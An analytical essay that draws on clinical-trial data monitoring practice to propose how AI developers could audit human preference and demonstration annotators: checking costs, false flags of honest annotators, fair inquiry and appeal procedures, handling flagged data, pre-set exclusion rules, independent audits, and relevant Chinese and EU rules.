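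Imperfect checks can help. In the earlier example, where 20% of labels came from people who always picked the longer answer, the shorter answer regains its majority if the auditor removes just over a fifth of those people's labels. But the auditor would need to remove nearly all of them to recover the longer answer's true share of 40%.

Tudur Smith and colleagues suggest that a trial could guard against random errors by enrolling more patients, where that is ethical. Buying more labels is the equivalent for human data, but neither approach corrects errors that consistently favour one side. An auditor should therefore run a few inexpensive tests for shared bias before the developer spends the whole budget on more labels.

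### Four ways to spend the money

| Method | What drives the cost | Evidence on cost from trials | Best use in annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | The number of items | $18 per field in I-SPY COVID | Demonstrations where a mistake could be dangerous |
| Check a sample | The number of annotators | Less than half the on-site hours of full checks in ADAMON | Careless annotators and the overall error rate |
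| Test all the data centrally | Mostly an analyst's time | About a tenth of the price of SDV for survival in the UK cancer trial | Biases that show up across many labels |
| Improve data capture | Mostly setting up the software | Error rate of 0.29% after automatic copying, 0.37% before | Mistakes that the annotation tool could prevent |

Full source data verification (SDV) leaves fewer errors than partial SDV, but the difference can be too small to matter. Kondo and colleagues cite three trials in which the error rate was 0.27% with full SDV and 0.53% with partial SDV. If these were the rates of flipped labels in preference data, moving from partial to full SDV would be worth only about 1% of the price of a label.

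Sampling can also save less than it appears to. In Kondo and colleagues' 67-patient trial, full checks took 11.99 hours on site per patient and partial checks took 9.67. They report a saving of 30%, but these hours work out to 19%. Not all the evidence favours partial checks, either. They also cite Optimon, a French study that randomly assigned sites to full or risk-adapted monitoring and could not show that the risk-adapted plan was as good.

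Central tests cost less per label as a project grows. Suppose an analyst spends two weeks on them at a cost of $8,000. If the flip rate is 10%, the tests would have to lower it to about 8.3% to pay for themselves on a $100,000 project, but only to 9.7% on a $500,000 project. The tests also cover every annotator, but someone still has to investigate the people they flag.

Better data capture should probably come first, because the other methods depend on records that the software must save during collection. The I-SPY evidence is encouraging but limited. The error rate fell by about a fifth at sites that introduced automatic copying, but the software copied only a small part of the data, and the sites may also have improved with practice.

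From April 2021, I-SPY COVID had an experienced coordinator work with each new site by video call while its staff entered data for their first five patients. A vendor could easily do the same with each new annotator's first five tasks. If that took an hour of a reviewer's time at $60, it would add 30 cents per label for an annotator who goes on to label 200 pairs, and three cents for one who labels 2,000.

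## What should follow when an annotator is flagged?

A flag should lead to an inquiry rather than immediate dismissal, because even a fairly accurate test can flag as many honest annotators as cheats. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 annotators cheat, and that a test catches 90% of the cheats and clears 95% of the honest annotators. It will flag 45 of the 50 cheats and about 48 of the 950 honest annotators. The share of flagged annotators who are honest depends heavily on how common cheating is.

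| Annotators who cheat | Cheats flagged, per 1,000 annotators | Honest annotators flagged | Share of flagged annotators who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 50 | 85% |
| 5% | 45 | 48 | 51% |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |

Frequent testing makes this worse. If a vendor runs the test every month and the results are independent, 46% of honest annotators will be flagged at least once within a year. A second test of a different kind helps a great deal. If it is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, only about 5% of the people who fail both will be honest. But mistakes are often related. An expert who works fast and writes tersely might fail tests of both speed and text length.

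Vendors have accused the wrong people. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI had left project files open to anyone with the link. Ticong (2025) reports in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that spreadsheets listed contractors' personal email addresses next to labels such as "high quality" and "cheating". One file was titled "move all cheating taskers", and others named contractors who had been "mistakenly banned". Anyone with the link could edit some of these files, so an accusation may not have come from a reviewer. Scale AI said it was investigating and had disabled public sharing. Ticong doesn't say how many bans were mistaken, so the article doesn't show how often the company was wrong.

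### What trial sponsors do

The European Medicines Agency's guideline tells sponsors to respond in proportion to the problem. If a breach could seriously affect patients or results, the sponsor should find the root cause, correct it, and confirm that the correction worked. The sponsor should consider ending a site's participation if a significant problem persists despite these efforts. In practice, the steps usually run like this:

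1. Software creates a signal when a site crosses a threshold.
2. The trial team reviews the signal and closes it if there is a harmless explanation.
3. Otherwise, a monitor asks the site what happened and retrains staff if necessary.
4. The team watches new data before it closes the signal.
5. If the problem continues or looks deliberate, the sponsor can order an audit for cause, meaning one prompted by a specific concern, and then exclude the site.

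de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2022), in *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?*, describe a site in a cancer trial that had reported no adverse events in 16 patient visits, when the average for the trial implied about 13. The team retrained the staff, who then began to report events. Some of these had started before the signal, which confirmed that the site had been failing to report them. A monitor who treated the missing events as proof of fraud would have lost a site that only needed clearer instructions.

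### Does it help to ask?

*Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* is the largest study of statistical signals. It followed 1,111 sites in 159 trials whose data inconsistency score had crossed the usual threshold and whose signals the trial team had investigated. Some sites qualified more than once, making 1,264 cases. The score fell between the opening of the first signal and the closing of the last in 83% of cases, and was back below the threshold in 64%. The study also looked at 43 high-scoring sites in two older trials that had used no central monitoring, where scores fell in 56% of cases.

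The gap of 27 points probably overstates the benefit. Sites selected for unusually high scores tend to have lower ones later even if nobody intervenes (regression to the mean), and the older trials allow for this only roughly. Three of the eight sites from one of those trials improved, as did 21 of the 35 from the other. The published confidence intervals don't overlap, but two trials are too few to show how much such results vary between trials.

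The comparison also favoured monitoring in two ways. The final score in the older trials dates from the end of the study, but in the monitored trials it dates from when the team chose to close its signals, which is more likely once the numbers look better. The monitored group also left out sites where the team had immediately dismissed every signal, for instance because the patients were older than elsewhere. Such harmless differences tend to persist, and the older trials had no team to exclude those sites. All five researchers work for or hold stock in CluePoints, which sells the software.

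A falling score is also an imperfect measure of quality, since it means only that a site has become more like the others. At one site, the team closed 15 of 19 signals immediately, mostly because the patients were unusually ill. They investigated the other four, which concerned missing data and unreported adverse events, and three of those improved. The site's overall score still rose from 1.6 to 3.31.

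The companion study by de Viron and colleagues covered key risk indicators at 1,676 sites in 212 trials. The statistical score improved for 83% of signals, but there was no comparison group. When monitors followed up signals about adverse events, they could not confirm a problem in most cases, yet reporting moved towards the average at 58 of 73 sites. The researchers think the conversation with monitors made staff more careful, but regression to the mean could also explain much of the change.

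The strongest evidence comes from individual cases in which a later record confirmed the fault, such as the adverse events with earlier start dates. These cases show that asking can correct an honest mistake, but the studies don't show how often it does, or whether it works on people who cheat.

### A procedure for annotators

Vendors have less reason than sponsors to ask questions before removing someone, because they can replace an annotator far more easily than a sponsor can replace a hospital. *High pay, chaotic scheduling* (Bitter, 2026) describes a contractor who was training AI through Uber and lost the job after about a week, in an email that gave no reason. The dismissal may have had nothing to do with cheating, but an annotator who receives such an email can't correct a mistake, whether it was their own or the vendor's.

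A developer could require its vendors to follow steps like those in trials:

1. Keep the flagged work out of training for now, but don't delete it or withhold pay.
2. Look for a harmless cause, such as harder tasks, new instructions or a default button.
3. Show the annotator some of the items and ask how they did them.
4. If they misunderstood a rule, explain it and check their next 30 items.
5. If the problem continues or looks deliberate, have an independent auditor examine the logs and offer the annotator a supervised session.
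6. Remove the annotator only after this, with a written reason and an appeal to someone who took no part in the decision.

Nobody appears to have tested this adapted procedure on annotators, but it need not cost much. If each annotator has labelled 500 pairs at $2 a label, and each of the 93 flagged cases takes a reviewer an hour at $60, the inquiry costs about $5,600. The developer paid about $48,000 for the labels of the 48 innocent people.

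The check after retraining should use only new work. In the companion study, indicators based on a site's most recent entries improved most, partly because indicators covering the whole trial still included the old problem. An annotator with 20% bad items among their first 400 and 2% among the next 100 still has an overall rate of 16.4%, which would hide the improvement.

Retraining won't stop an annotator who cheats deliberately, and explaining the flag may teach them how to avoid being flagged again. The reviewer can reduce this risk by discussing particular items without revealing the threshold or every signal the software records. A vendor may also need to suspend an annotator immediately if, for example, someone else is clearly using the account. The annotator should still get a reason and a chance to respond.

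### What to do with the data

A developer can drop the flagged work, relabel it, give it less weight in training, or train with and without it and compare the results. The best choice depends on the kind of error. In the next table, 5% of annotators cheat, everyone has labelled the same number of pairs, and the test is the one described at the start. The middle column uses the flip-rate formula to show how many clean labels every 1,000 labels are worth if the cheats click at random. The last column is for cheats who always pick the longer answer, which 40% of careful people prefer.

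| Treatment of the flagged work | Value if cheats click at random | Recorded share for the longer answer if cheats always pick it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it all | 903 | 43.0% |
| Drop it all | 898 | 40.3% |
| Count each label as half | 922 | 41.7% |
| Investigate, then drop only the cheats' work | 945 | 40.3% |
| Have unflagged annotators relabel it all | 989 | 40.3% |

If the cheats click at random, dropping all the flagged work is slightly worse for the developer than keeping it, because it removes as many good labels as bad ones. Giving each flagged label half weight works better than dropping it or keeping it at full weight. But if the cheats share a bias, dropping their work removes nearly all of the bias, while half weight removes less than half of it.

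Investigating does well in both columns, but the table assumes the investigation's conclusion is always correct. Relabelling scores highest but means paying for another 93 labels per 1,000. If the errors are random, the developer could instead keep all the existing labels and spend that money on new pairs, which would help about as much as relabelling. Relabelling is therefore most useful when the flagged annotators may share a bias or when the developer has no more prompts on the topic.

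Reducing the weight of a flagged annotator's data works less well for demonstrations than for preferences. Dangerous medical advice is still dangerous at half weight, so the developer should hold it back until an expert has read it.

Training with and without the flagged work resembles a sensitivity analysis, in which a trial's statisticians repeat the main calculation without a doubtful site. This takes less compute with a small reward model than with a full language model. Removing any data changes a model a little, so the developer should also train several times with the flagged work included, each time leaving out an equally large random sample of unflagged work. If removing the flagged work changes the results no more than removing these samples does, the test provides no evidence that the flagged work matters.

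The answers used to score these models should come from supervised annotators or experts. If they come from the same annotators as the training data, a model that has learned a shared bias will score well because of it.

### Why the rule should come first

Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, sponsors should define in advance who will be left out of an analysis and document the reason for each exclusion. Once they know which patients received which treatment, they should change the data or the planned analysis only in exceptional circumstances. Without this limit, they could keep excluding sites until the drug appeared to work.

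A developer that tries many cleaning rules can fool itself in the same way. Suppose ten rules make no real difference, but chance moves each model's benchmark score by a standard deviation of half a point. On average, the best-scoring rule will look about 0.8 points better than it is. The developer may then adopt a useless rule and treat the people it excluded as proven cheats.

Removing inconsistent annotators can flip majority verdicts, so a developer that chooses its exclusion rule after seeing the verdicts could pick one that removes opinions it dislikes. The developer should write down the thresholds, the evidence needed for exclusion and how it will treat the data before it sees how any exclusion changes the labels or the model. If annotators cheat in a way the developer didn't foresee, it can depart from the rule but should record why.

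Relabelling needs similar care. Under the guideline, a sponsor shouldn't change what a site entered unless the change is justified, documented and agreed in advance with the doctor in charge there. A developer could keep the original label beside the new one and restore the original if the annotator wins an appeal.

### Who should audit?

Neither the vendor nor the developer is a neutral judge. A vendor that finds widespread cheating may owe its customer a refund, so it has a reason to blame a few individuals or to find nothing. A developer may gain from rejecting work if it then doesn't have to pay for it. The annotator has the most to lose but usually has the least access to the records.

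In trials, the guideline separates audits from routine data monitoring. Auditors have to be independent of the trial or process they examine, and they judge whether the monitoring works. The sponsor is responsible for overseeing its contractors, including any important tasks they pass on to subcontractors. Government inspectors can examine records directly, including those held by contractors. To protect the auditors' independence, inspectors should not routinely ask for the sponsor's audit reports, but they can when they suspect a serious breach.

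A developer could copy much of this by contract. It could hire an outside auditor for a fee that doesn't depend on the findings, and give that auditor direct access to the vendor's logs. Without a law, though, no inspector would check whether the developer had done so.

### Rules for human feedback data

The closest legal parallel appears to be a Chinese national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025) covers both preference data and demonstrations. It sets out duties for the organisation that manages the annotators:

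- Annotators have to pass a test before they start. The organisation retrains and retests them regularly, and suspends or removes those who fail.
- Nobody may review their own work, and an arbitrator settles disagreements and keeps a record.
- Staff check a sample of every batch. Those who check by hand must not have worked on that batch.
- The log of each correction includes the old and new content, both people involved and both times.
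- At least one reviewer has to approve every item meant to make a model safer. If more than 5% of these items fail, the whole batch is void.

The last rule resembles a quality tolerance limit, but it also discards the work of careful annotators who happened to be in a bad batch. Because the organisation does the checking, the rule gives it a reason to record fewer errors as well as to prevent them. The standard doesn't require the organisation to hear an annotator's side before removing them. Outside assessors may use the standard, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

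The State Administration for Market Regulation issued this standard as recommended, not mandatory. It may still carry weight, because a related standard that supports the registration of AI services, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, refers to it. "Safety" is also broader here than in a clinical trial. CSET's introduction to a draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), explains that it includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. An annotator could therefore fail a safety check for an honest political answer.

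The European Union's AI Act instead requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) states that the summary covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning. Regulators can check the summary and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

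According to *What is the Content Training Summary Template?*, a guide from the compliance company ISMS.online, the template's category for other data sources includes datasets labelled by people the developer commissioned. The public may therefore learn that a developer used such data. But the notice describes the data processing section as covering copyright and illegal content, and doesn't mention the accuracy of human labels. A developer could apparently fill in the summary correctly without revealing how many annotators it had flagged or what it did with their work.

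### What researchers disclose

Published research often omits these points too. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 language technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers usually gave basic facts about the annotation work but often left out what a reader would need to judge its quality.

| Detail | Tasks for which the paper gave it |
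|---|---|
| How the team recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

If a paper doesn't include its annotation guidelines or describe how annotators were trained, a reader can't tell whether an excluded annotator cheated or never received clear instructions. Papers that used annotators to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that used them to build a dataset. In 2022, the field's main conferences introduced a checklist with questions for authors about annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that reporting didn't improve substantially right away, and that it improved more slowly after the checklist than before.

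The AI model Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted these details from the papers. On a test set, it agreed with the researchers' final answers about as often as two people agreed with each other, so individual figures may be slightly wrong. The true rates across the field may be lower, because the search favoured papers that emphasise annotation. Teams may also have taken steps that their papers don't report.

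Clinical trial sponsors have to describe important quality problems, and what they did about them, in the trial's final report. An AI developer could do the same without naming anyone. It could publish how many annotators it flagged, cleared, retrained and removed, how much data it excluded, and whether the exclusions changed the model.
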